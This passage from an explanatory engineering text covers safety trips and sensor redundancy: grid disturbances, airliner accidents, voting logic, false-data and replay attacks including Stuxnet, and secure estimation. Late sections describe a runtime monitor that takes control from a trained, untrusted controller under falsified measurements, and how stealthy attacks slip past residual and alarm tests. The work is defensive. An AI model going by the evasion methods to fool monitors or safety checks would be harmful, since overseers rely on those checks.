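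The 57 Hz setting came from a misunderstanding. NERC's standard listed how long generators must stay connected at each frequency, and its entry for 57 Hz and below was "instantaneous trip". Manufacturers took this to mean their inverters must trip at those frequencies. NERC recommended reviewing the standard to make clear that a generator may trip at those frequencies if its equipment needs protection, but doesn't have to.

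The inverter manufacturer and the Californian grid operator agreed to delay inverter trips by five seconds for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. A 42-millisecond fault can't cause a false reading that lasts that long. They also cut the wait before restarting from about five minutes to 150 seconds. For momentary cessation, NERC recommended that inverters restore output within five seconds.

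The fire caused no general blackout, and the frequency recovered in about seven minutes. But once the operators knew what to look for, they found 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers another during the Canyon 2 fire of October 2017, and a speaker on Western Power Pool's *Power Insights Podcast Episode 2* described a loss of about 1,000 MW at San Fernando as the fifth disturbance in the series.

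### The Iberian blackout

The trips at Blue Cut removed power without setting off further trips, but in Spain on 28 April 2025, trips caused more trips by raising the voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, a measure of the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many Spanish solar and wind plants were absorbing it, so when one tripped because of high voltage, the voltage rose for its neighbours.

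The trouble began half an hour earlier with oscillations in the grid. Operators reduced exports to France and switched in 11 transmission lines, which damped the oscillations but, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), worsened the overvoltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence of major trips that followed:

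| Time | Generation lost | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Five provinces |

The first trip came from overvoltage protection on the 220 kV side of a transformer. The main grid on the other side was at 417.9 kV, within the usual European limit of 420 kV (Modern Power Systems, *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, 2025). The plants behind the transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. Albustami and Taha (*The Iberian Blackout*, 2025) calculate that the grid had already lost about 100 MVAr of absorption in the preceding minute, when other renewable plants reduced their output by 500 MW. Those plants operated at a fixed power factor, so their absorption rose and fell with their output, regardless of the voltage.

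A stopped power grid leaves people without electricity and can be hard to restart. The Spanish and Portuguese grids began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it responds to low frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage. Five seconds later, the last link to France opened and the system collapsed. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), more than 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed.

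Power Magazine reports that some generators had overvoltage protection set below the required values, and that some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) adds that at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements, though the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips it examined in the final seconds. Correct settings would not have removed the danger, because Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A generator could therefore comply with the rules and still disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

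ENTSO-E finds no single root cause for the blackout. Conventional generators gave less voltage support than expected, and operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. About 58% of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so the trips seem to have spread the blackout more than started it.

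### Ride-through

The main reply to simultaneous trips is a ride-through requirement, which obliges equipment to stay connected during a disturbance of a given size and duration. The standard in force at the time of the Blue Cut fire set these minimum times for low frequency in western North America:

| Frequency | Generator must stay connected for |
|---|---|
| Above 59.4 Hz | No time limit |
| 58.4 to 59.4 Hz | 180 seconds |
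| 57.8 to 58.4 Hz | 30 seconds |
| 57.3 to 57.8 Hz | 7.5 seconds |
| 57.0 to 57.3 Hz | 0.75 seconds |
| 57.0 Hz or below | No minimum |

Waiting to confirm a reading uses up some of the equipment's margin. If the tank's trip waited five seconds to confirm a high reading, its setting would have to be 5 mm lower, a small change that is worthwhile to avoid tripping on a momentary glitch. The electronics in an inverter can burn out in a fraction of a second, so its designers can't delay every trip and have to build stronger equipment or accept some disconnections.

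Old equipment limits what a new rule can achieve. One manufacturer told NERC that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. After the Iberian blackout, the panel recommended that even small rooftop systems should ride through high voltages. It also wanted Spain to keep its grid between 380 and 420 kV, which would keep normal voltage at least 15 kV below the lowest level at which a compliant generator may disconnect.

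### Staged states and staggered action

Between normal operation and a full stop, designers can define intermediate states. At the tank there might be four:

- Hold: continue the present delivery, accept no new one and have someone check the level.
- Reduce: halve the flow.
- Isolate: divert the pipeline to another tank and shut the inlet valve.
- Stop: shut down the pipeline's pumps as well.

Halving the flow more than doubles the time for which the tank stays recoverable. Starting from a true level of 9.5 m at full flow, the tank stays recoverable for 435 seconds, until the level reaches 9.935 m. At half flow, the level rises only 32.5 mm during the 65 seconds that the trip needs, so the recoverable set extends to 9.9675 m, which the level takes 935 seconds to reach.

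Each stage needs a deadline, or the plant could stay in "hold" while the fault goes unaddressed. More stages also mean more software and more combinations to test, and HSE prefers simple protective measures to complex ones. A sensible compromise is to let software choose among the milder stages while the plant is well inside its recoverable set, and to have a de-energise-to-trip circuit make the final stop regardless of what the software chooses.

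Units in a large fleet can stop at different times. If the 10,000 solar units stopped at evenly spaced moments over ten minutes, the grid would lose about 1.7 MW each second, and other generators could make up the loss. Staggering suits stops that can wait, such as those for a software update or a suspected defect, but not a unit that is seconds away from its own hard limit. It may not help in an overvoltage cascade either, because each early trip raises the voltage for the units still running.

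Restarting needs the same care, because if every unit waits exactly 150 seconds after a trip, 1 GW returns as abruptly as it left. The Iberian panel asked for rules on reconnecting distributed solar generation after a blackout, because uncoordinated reconnection can bring down the small, fragile sections of grid that operators restore first.

### When permission to act is withdrawn

A machine without a fault may also have to stop because a person or supervisory system has withdrawn its permission to act. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that industrial robots need approved exit states for such stops. A physical action takes time, and stopping halfway can create a hazard, such as when a robot arm obeys a stop order by freezing while it holds a heavy part over a walkway.

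Existing fail positions and safety functions may provide suitable exits, but Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check that they cover withdrawal of permission, which differs from a fault. A robot that loses permission may be working properly, and its next movement may be safe but no longer authorised. The article recommends withdrawing permission at random points in a task and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit and what authority remained throughout.

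If the tank's controller lost all authority during a delivery and the valve stayed in its last position, the fuel would keep flowing. It is better to remove the controller's authority to open the valve but keep its authority to close it. Any delay before this change takes effect at the valve needs a margin, just as the trip's response time does. If the operators withdrew permission because they suspect that the controller is compromised, something other than the controller has to close the valve.

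## Faulty sensors, redundancy and voting

The trip setting of 9.885 m protects the example tank only while the gauge stays within its stated error of 0.05 m. Gauges clog, wear out and come back from repair wrongly adjusted. Software can find many of these faults by checking whether readings are physically possible, and extra gauges can compensate for some of the rest. Airliners use both methods, and investigators have used flight recorder data to reconstruct in detail how each can fail.

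### Five faults and four checks

| Fault | Example at the tank | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking | The reading jumps from 9 m to 14 m and back | Range or rate of change |
| Noisy | Successive readings scatter by 0.3 m | Rate of change |
| Stuck | The reading stays at 9 m while fuel flows in | Physical balance |
| Drifting | The error grows by 10 mm a day | Second gauge |
| Biased | Every reading is 0.3 m too low | Second gauge |

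A range check rejects readings that the tank can't produce. Fuel overflows at 10 m, so the check rejects a level reading of 14 m. It takes little computation but misses every wrong reading within the range.

A rate check compares successive readings. In one second the level rises by at most 1 mm and a healthy gauge's error changes by at most 100 mm, so a jump of more than 101 mm means the gauge is faulty. Averaging smooths out smaller noise but adds delay. The average of the last ten one-second readings lags 4.5 seconds behind a steady rise, so the trip setting has to be 4.5 mm lower.

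A physical balance compares the gauge with other quantities that determine the level. For a tank with cross-sectional area A:

expected rise = (volume in − volume out) / A

During a 5,000-second delivery, the example tank's level should rise 5 m. If the flow measurements can be wrong by 1%, the expected rise is uncertain by 50 mm. The gauge's error can also change by 100 mm between the start and the end, so a difference of more than 150 mm between the measured and expected rise means something is wrong. A stuck gauge fails this test within two minutes.

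The balance does not detect a constant bias, because the bias cancels out, and it is poor at detecting slow drift. A gauge that drifts by 10 mm a day moves less than 1 mm during one delivery. Extending the calculation over ten deliveries captures more of the drift, but the flow error then builds up to half a metre.

A second gauge can reveal both faults, but only if they are large enough. Two healthy gauges can differ by 0.10 m, so the software has to tolerate that much. If one gauge reads 0.15 m too low and the other 0.05 m too low, the software detects no fault. A trip based on the worse gauge would then start at a true level of 10.035 m, after the tank had begun to overflow. A trip based on the higher reading would still start in time.

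### Voting

When two gauges disagree, the difference doesn't show which is faulty, so engineers set a voting rule in advance. Each sensor, with its wiring and logic, forms a channel that can signal a trip, and the rule sets how many channels must do so before the valve shuts.

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a dangerously high level and a 1% chance of signalling a trip at a normal level. Suppose also that the channels fail independently, and that each gauge sends the same reading to every computer that uses it.

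- With one-out-of-two voting, either channel can shut the valve. The trip fails only if both channels miss the high level, which has a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001. But a false call from either causes a spurious trip, with a probability of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199.
- With two-out-of-two voting, both channels must call for the trip. The figures swap, so spurious trips become very rare and missed trips almost twice as likely as with a single sensor.
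- With two-out-of-three voting, an error needs at least two faulty channels. The probability of either kind of error is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

One-out-of-two voting suits a tank where stopping a delivery causes little disruption. Two-out-of-two voting is a poor choice for overfill protection because it makes the system more likely to miss an overfill. Two-out-of-three voting reduces the probability of both missed overfills and unnecessary stops by a factor of more than 30, but it requires a third sensor.

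### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts at once. A technician may calibrate three gauges with the same faulty instrument, or frost may block them all on the same night. To allow for this, engineers can attribute a fraction of each gauge's failures to causes that affect all three.

Assume that this fraction is 5%, a figure chosen for illustration. Of the 1% failure probability, 0.0005 is then shared and 0.0095 remains independent. For two-out-of-three voting:

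0.0005 + 3 × 0.0095² × 0.9905 + 0.0095³ ≈ 0.0008

The table applies the same assumption to both kinds of error.

| Voting rule | Missed, all independent | Spurious, all independent | Missed, 5% shared | Spurious, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.0006 | 0.0194 |
| Two out of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.0194 | 0.0006 |
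| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Three out of five | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

If all failures were independent, going from three sensors to five would make errors about 30 times rarer. If 5% of failures are shared, the same change lowers the probability of error only from 0.0008 to 0.0005, and adding more identical sensors cannot lower it below 0.0005. The calculation also doesn't account for someone deliberately falsifying several gauges.

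### Different measuring principles

Reducing the shared fraction is more effective than adding sensors. If it fell from 5% to 1%, three sensors would have an error probability of about 0.0004, which is lower than that of five sensors with the 5% fraction. The usual method is diversity, which means measuring the same quantity by different physical principles. At the tank, one gauge could follow a float, another could time a radar echo from the surface, and a third could measure the pressure at the bottom. A sticky deposit can then jam the float without affecting the pressure, and foam can weaken the radar echo without stopping the float.

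Gauges of different kinds disagree more in normal use. If a delivery of fuel is 2% less dense than the pressure gauge's calibration assumes, the gauge reads 0.18 m too low at a level of 9 m. The software must either correct for density or tolerate larger differences between gauges, and tolerating them makes a small bias harder to find. Diversity also has to extend beyond the sensors, because three kinds of gauge that share a power supply or a signal converter can still fail together, much as Buncefield's three alarms did when the one gauge feeding them failed.

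### The 737 MAX

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The Boeing 737 MAX has a vane on each side of the nose to measure this angle. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is high by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS used only one of the two vanes on each flight.

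On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack vane of Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21° too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. The vane had most likely left a repair shop with the wrong calibration, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. A switch on the shop's test instrument could introduce a bias if left in the wrong position, and the final test would not detect the error because it was made with the switch in the same position.

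Comparing the two vanes' readings would have exposed the fault. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display a warning when the readings differed, but because of a software mistake the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen.

Vane failures were rare. Boeing told KNKT of 25 stall-warning activations in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, most of them caused by such failures. The greater problem was how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in response to one wrong reading. During development, Boeing had raised the maximum movement from 0.6° to 2.5° per activation. Whenever the pilots adjusted the stabiliser themselves and released the switch, MCAS reset and could move it again five seconds later. Near the end of the flight, the force on the control column reached 103 pounds, while the regulations allowed for 75.

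Boeing had classified an unintended activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so the rules did not require a second sensor. Its simulator tests covered an unintended movement of 0.6°, but not one of 2.5° or repeated activations. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, though they landed safely. KNKT concludes that a more severe classification should have ruled out reliance on one vane.

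A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after a false reading from one vane again activated MCAS. The two accidents killed 346 people, as Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported. The US aviation regulator's review (FAA, 2020) describes a redesign in which MCAS compares both vanes. The redesign also limits MCAS to one activation for each high-angle event and caps the total movement it can command, so that pilots can keep the aircraft level with the control column alone. The cap would still protect the aircraft if the comparison failed.

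### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down, then did so again less than three minutes later. The movements injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to a separate air data unit. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), only one unit was faulty, and it was sending brief spikes of false data.

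The flight control computers used the median of three values for most quantities. A median would have blocked these spikes, because if one sensor shows 50.6° and the other two are near the true value of 2.3°, the median is also near 2.3°.

Airbus had made an exception for the angle of attack because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left one. To reduce the effect of this common cause, the computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with several safeguards:

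- If a sensor differed from the median by more than a threshold for over one second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 crossed the threshold even briefly, the computers used the last valid value for the next 1.2 seconds.
- In normal operation, they limited how fast the value they used could change.

When the 1.2 seconds ended, however, the computers accepted one new average without comparing the sensors again or limiting the change. A spike lasting less than a second could therefore start the hold without causing a rejection, and another spike that was present when the hold ended would pass straight through. In Airbus's simulation of the first pitch-down, the result was:

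(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26°

The computers treated this as an approaching stall and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10° to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the pitch.

The ATSB lists checks that could have prevented the problem or reduced its effect, including checking each sensor's range, limiting its rate of change, and comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. The last check resembles the tank's flow balance. In level flight the two angles are nearly equal, so an angle of attack of 26° makes no sense when the nose is only slightly raised.

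Adding checks can also introduce errors. Airbus had redesigned this algorithm after finding a problem in flight tests, and the redesign created the gap. No other case was known in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find the gap. A safety notice from ATSB (2011) records a further redesign that stops false data from any one unit affecting the algorithm.

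### Air France Flight 447

Three sensors of the same type failed almost together on Air France Flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, which are forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Each had a heater, but ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them, and the indicated speed then drops sharply. The French investigators' *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) gives the example of an A330 flying at 272 knots but indicating 97.

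The flight control computers normally used the median of the three speeds. If one deviated too far, they rejected it and averaged the other two. If those two then disagreed, the computers rejected both and switched to a mode with fewer protections, which no longer prevented a stall. They also switched modes if the voted speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second.

On Flight 447, two of the three airspeed readings had dropped by 02:10:05, and the third dropped at 02:10:07. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, and the flight controls changed mode at about the same time. The computers had correctly stopped relying on the airspeed readings, but the crew then had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and without a reliable airspeed. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. In a simulation the investigators ran without his inputs, the aircraft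 rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

The captain's and co-pilot's speed systems were both working again by 02:10:46 at the latest, and the aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28. The accident began with the loss of the probes to icing, but BEA also attributes it to the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall.

The crew could also have used an emergency procedure that gives pitch and engine thrust settings to keep the aircraft at a safe speed without any probe. BEA studied 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s and found no sign in the recordings or crew accounts that anyone had applied this procedure. In two of these cases, an autopilot was back in use while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong.

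The stall warning relied on the angle-of-attack vanes, which work on a different principle from the probes, but its software made it depend on the probes' airspeed data too. The software used airspeed to set the warning threshold and treated the vanes as invalid if all three speeds were below 60 knots. False low speeds probably silenced the warning soon after the probes iced up. Later, the warning stopped whenever all three vane readings became invalid, even though the aircraft was still stalled.

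### When there is no majority

Suppose two gauges on the example tank show 9.3 m and 9.7 m. Healthy gauges can't differ by that much, so at least one is wrong. Their average, 9.5 m, matches neither reading, just as the 26° on the Qantas flight matched no sensor. It is safer to use 9.7 m, the reading nearer the hard limit. If at least one gauge is healthy, the true level is no higher than 9.75 m, so it would take at least 185 seconds for the tank to leave its recoverable set at 9.935 m.

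The software can use that time to compare each gauge with the flow balance. If the comparison does not show which gauge is right, the valve should shut by the time the higher gauge reads 9.885 m. If both gauges may be faulty, their readings no longer set an upper bound on the level, and the valve should shut at once.

Three gauges can also fail to produce a majority, for instance if they read 9.1, 9.4 and 9.7 m. A voter that takes the median would still output 9.4 m, so it needs a separate check that at least two readings agree.

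Shutting the valve works because it puts the tank in a safe state. The nearest equivalent for MCAS is to switch itself off. In the redesign, if the vane readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. According to the FAA, if an electrical fault shows which vane has failed, MCAS instead continues with the other one. The aircraft then depends on a single vane again, but the limits on MCAS's authority remain.

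Airspeed is harder because an aircraft has to keep flying at some speed. The fallback has to use other measurements, such as pitch and thrust, and designers must decide whether software or the crew will apply it. The 13 other cases are a reason not to rely on a surprised crew to remember the procedure.

Holding the last good value is suitable only for short gaps, because the value becomes less accurate as it ages. When the hold ends, the next reading should have to pass every normal check, the step that was missing on the A330.

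Staff also need to know when the voter has rejected a sensor. On the A330, the crew got no warning when an air data unit was rejected. Designers also have to choose how a two-out-of-three system votes after it loses a sensor. Two-out-of-two voting raises the chance of a missed trip to about 2%, while one-out-of-two voting raises the chance of a spurious trip to the same level. One-out-of-two is the better choice for the tank, with a deadline for repairing the third gauge to limit spurious trips.

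## Deliberately falsified measurements

The voting calculations for the tank's gauges do not apply to an attacker, who can choose which gauges to falsify and by how much. If an attacker makes two of the three gauges show 9.0 m when the true level is 9.9 m, the median is 9.0 m and the valve stays open. Instead of a failure probability, engineers need the number of sensors an attacker can falsify before the limit is at risk.

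### Errors that fit the model

Software in a power grid's control centre collects readings from meters across the grid and calculates the state that fits them best. To find bad meters, it subtracts the reading each meter should show in that state from the actual reading. If the combined size of these differences, called residuals, exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. Engineers set the threshold so that ordinary meter errors seldom trigger a report.

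This test catches a broken meter because its reading conflicts with the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the test can miss deliberately falsified readings. If an attacker changes the readings exactly as a different state of the grid would have changed them, the best-fitting state shifts to match. The expected readings shift with it, so every residual stays the same, and the estimate can be wrong by any amount and still pass the test.

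The flow balance at the tank has the same weakness. A falsified gauge that shows half the true rise during a delivery won't match the flow meter. But if the flow meter also shows half the true flow, the two readings agree while the tank fills twice as fast as they indicate.

In a longer version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated such errors on standard test grids. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into a chosen part of the estimate. The attacker would need to know the grid's current configuration, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and to alter meters that are often in guarded substations. The analysis also uses a linear approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice something odd. Such an attack is therefore difficult, but passing the residual test is no evidence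 that the measurements are free of it.

Any such test must also tolerate normal measurement errors, so it can miss falsifications of a similar size. In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who controls every sensor but keeps each reading close enough to the predicted one to avoid an alarm. If the plant settles by itself after a disturbance, as a warm room cools to the outside temperature, the error in the estimate of the plant's state stays bounded. In other plants, this error can grow without limit.

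The tank belongs to the second group, because fuel stays at whatever level it has reached. Suppose the estimator moves a fiftieth of the way from its predicted level to each new reading, and an alarm sounds if the reading and the prediction differ by more than 50 mm. Readings that are always 50 mm below the prediction lower the estimate by 1 mm every second, which cancels the predicted rise. The estimate then stays constant while the tank fills. A flow balance over the whole delivery would reveal this in about two minutes, unless the attacker can also falsify the flow data.

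A lower alarm threshold limits the damage but causes more false alarms. Stafström and colleagues find that when the threshold is high enough to avoid all false alarms, the worst-case error under attack is at least as large as in normal operation, and usually larger. A safety device that allows only for the normal error can then fail. In their simulation, false readings disabled a program meant to correct unsafe commands.

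### Replayed data and Stuxnet

An attacker can also replay genuine readings from an earlier time. According to *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026), replay attacks have attracted attention because they are simple, hard to notice and require no model of the plant. The replayed readings also contain realistic noise. If the fuel in the tank once stood at 5 m for an hour, a recording of that hour would pass every range and rate check during a delivery that began at 5 m. The flow balance would expose the attack unless the attacker also replayed the flow meter's readings.

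The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions. One changed the speed of the centrifuges. The other, more complex version targeted the plant's protection system and appeared in a sample submitted to a virus-scanning service in 2007.

The centrifuges at Natanz broke often. When one vibrated, valves isolated it so that the others could keep running. Isolating several in one group raised its gas pressure, which could damage more of them, so another valve released gas when a sensor showed that the pressure was too high. A version of Stuxnet infected the controllers that operated these valves and disconnected their legitimate program from the real input and output signals. Threatpost reports that this version could record 21 seconds of activity from the protection system. An account in Communications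 of the ACM says the malware played back recorded pressures, temperatures and rotor speeds, so that the centrifuges appeared to be running normally.

The amount of damage this did is uncertain. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers were infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The design was vulnerable in any case, because a single type of controller both read the pressure sensors and operated the relief valves, so whoever controlled it could defeat the protection and hide the evidence at the same time.

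One defence against replay is watermarking. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) describes the basic method as adding a small, usually random signal to the control commands. A detector with a copy of the signal checks whether the readings respond to it. Old recordings contain the response to old commands, so they fail the check. The tank's controller could briefly close the valve at secret, random times and check whether the level stops rising.

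These pauses would delay deliveries, wear out the valve and send pressure surges along the pipeline. The gauge's error can change by 100 mm, so in the worst case a pause would have to last more than 100 seconds to give a conclusive result, though a steadier gauge would allow shorter ones. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) mentions methods that weigh the information gained against the harm to control performance. It adds that most existing tests need an explicit model of the plant and suit only a small number of measurements.

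Watermarking also shows only that the readings respond to commands. A gauge that always reads half a metre too low would pass the check. An attacker who sees each command and can calculate the right response could also send false data that passes. Malware inside the controller, like Stuxnet, can see every command.

### How many false sensors an estimator can tolerate

A plant is observable from a set of sensors if their readings over time, together with the model and the commands, determine its complete state. For example, position readings over time determine a vehicle's speed, because speed is the rate at which position changes.

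Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, consider plants with linear equations and no noise, where an attacker may have falsified up to q sensors in any way. They prove that software can recover the exact state if and only if the plant remains observable no matter which 2q sensors are removed, a property called 2q-sparse observability.

An example with three thermometers shows why the number is 2q. Suppose three exact thermometers hang in a vat of water, and an attacker may have falsified the reading of at most one. The readings are 20, 20 and 80 °C. If the water were at 80 °C, two readings would be false, so the water must be at 20 °C.

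Now suppose there are only two thermometers, showing 20 and 80 °C. The water may be at 20 °C with the second thermometer false, or at 80 °C with the first one false. Both situations produce the same readings, so no program can tell them apart. Waiting doesn't help, since the attacker can make the false readings change over time as they would if the water really were at the other temperature.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose that two states, A and B, give identical readings on all but 2q sensors, and divide those 2q into two groups of q. Let the first group show its readings for state A and the second its readings for state B. The combined readings could come from state A with only the second group false, or from state B with only the first group false. Both explanations require just q false sensors, so nobody can tell which is right.

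Conversely, suppose two different states can each explain the readings with at most q false sensors. Then at most 2q sensors are false in at least one of the explanations. The remaining sensors are correct in both, so they give the same readings in both states, and the plant is not observable from them alone. Therefore, if the plant remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed, only one state can explain the readings with at most q false sensors.

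If q sensors are false and they make up half or more of the total, removing 2q sensors leaves none, and no method can recover the state. When every sensor measures the complete state, as each thermometer does, *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) requires at least 2q + 1 sensors, which means three sensors if one is false and five if two are.

When sensors measure different things, their total number can be a misleading guide to how many false ones a system can tolerate. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, describe a vehicle with eight sensors, two each for its position and speed along two axes. If it loses both speed sensors for one axis, it can still work out that speed from the position readings, but if it loses both position sensors, it cannot work out its position along that axis. The vehicle therefore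 cannot reliably recover its state even if only one of its eight sensors is false.

Detecting a false reading takes less redundancy than correcting it. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) relate this to error-correcting codes in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*. In such codes, the possible messages must differ in more places to allow correction than to allow detection.

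Real sensors also have noise, so even unfalsified ones disagree slightly. The method of Mishra and colleagues looks for a group of sensors whose readings stay consistent, over a long period, with an estimate based on that group. Its average error is no larger than the worst-case error of an estimator that already knows which sensors are falsified. The tank can use a simpler method, which is to take the median of three gauges. If one gauge is falsified, the median lies between the two unfalsified readings or equals one of them, so it is within 50 mm of the true level and the trip setting of 9.885 m remains correct.

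### Actions that are safe in every possible state

Keeping a system within a limit can require less information than recovering its state. Suppose the two thermometers in the water show 20 and 80 °C, and the water must stay below 85 °C. Switching off the heater keeps it below the limit whichever reading is correct. If the water is actually at 20 °C, this wastes heating time but creates no danger.

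Tan and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. Suppose an attacker may have falsified s of the p sensors. The software takes every possible group of p − s sensors, assumes that the group is honest and calculates which states fit its readings. It discards groups with conflicting readings and uses the model to bring the remaining states up to the present. It then chooses the command closest to the one the controller wanted that satisfies this condition in every remaining state:

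h(next state) ≥ (1 − c) · h(present state)

Here h measures the distance to the limit, and c is a fraction between 0 and 1. In the vehicle example, c is 0.05, so the distance can shrink by at most 5% in each step. The vehicle therefore slows as it approaches the limit and never crosses it.

In the simulation, three of the vehicle's eight sensors gave false measurements. The software checked the 56 possible groups of five sensors and found four possible states for the vehicle. It could not determine which was the true state, but it kept the vehicle's position and speed within their limits for all four, with only small changes to the intended commands.

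The method works only if a suitable command exists at every step. If the water must also stay above 15 °C and is cooling, readings of 20 and 80 °C may soon leave no safe choice, because heating could break the upper limit and not heating could break the lower one. Designers can check in advance which limits avoid this problem. For the vehicle with one false sensor, Tan and colleagues can guarantee a speed limit before the vehicle starts. Their method gives no such guarantee for a position limit, because an attacker can create doubt about the vehicle's position, though not its speed.

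The number of groups grows quickly. With 11 sensors, 5 of them false, there are 462. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) avoid checking them all. They divide the plant's behaviour into separate parts, find for each part the worst value that enough sensors support, and add these values together. This is much faster, but more cautious than necessary because the combined values may be impossible. In a simulation with 11 sensors, 5 of them false, the method kept an unstable plant within its limits, though it changed the intended commands more than the full search did.

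### Less information for a narrower limit

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks what information a monitor needs to take control from an untrusted program at the right time. In the example, a controller that learned its behaviour through training balances traffic between the cells of a mobile phone network. When a cell's load gets too close to the overload limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler fallback program that engineers have verified. The tank's trip does the same job when it overrides the controller and shuts the valve.

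Suppose the monitor may intervene only when the load has actually left its normal range. Al-Eryani proves that, without noise, the monitor can keep every cell within its limit despite q false measurement channels if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable. If the limit concerns only part of the state, a weaker condition is enough. Whichever 2q channels are removed, any states that the remaining channels cannot distinguish must have the same value of the limited quantity.

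In a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, the monitor could tolerate one false channel when the limit applied to every cell, two when it applied to a single cell, and three when it applied to the total load. A limit on three cells brought no improvement. Across 32 simulated networks, applying the limit to the total load helped in 78%, but never in those arranged as a one-way chain.

Overfill protection has a similarly narrow task. It must detect whether the fuel level is too high, but it doesn't need the fuel's temperature or origin. A false temperature reading does no harm unless the software uses it to calculate the level.

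### Trusted measurement channels

Six of the ring's channels use reports from phones, which an attacker can buy and control. The others are base-station counters, which phones can influence by creating traffic but cannot falsify.

With three such counters, the general theorem allows two false channels, because it assumes that an attacker could falsify any channel. If the attacker cannot falsify the counters, the monitor can tolerate six false channels, which is every phone-based channel, because the three counters determine the state by themselves and the monitor can ignore the phones. Two counters were not enough to determine the state, and the number of tolerable false channels stayed at one. The benefit therefore appears only when the trusted channels are sufficient on their own.

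The counters' positions matter too. Two neighbouring counters allowed for two false channels, while two on opposite sides of the ring allowed for only one. Al-Eryani warns that a different network might give the opposite result, so engineers should calculate the best positions for each network.

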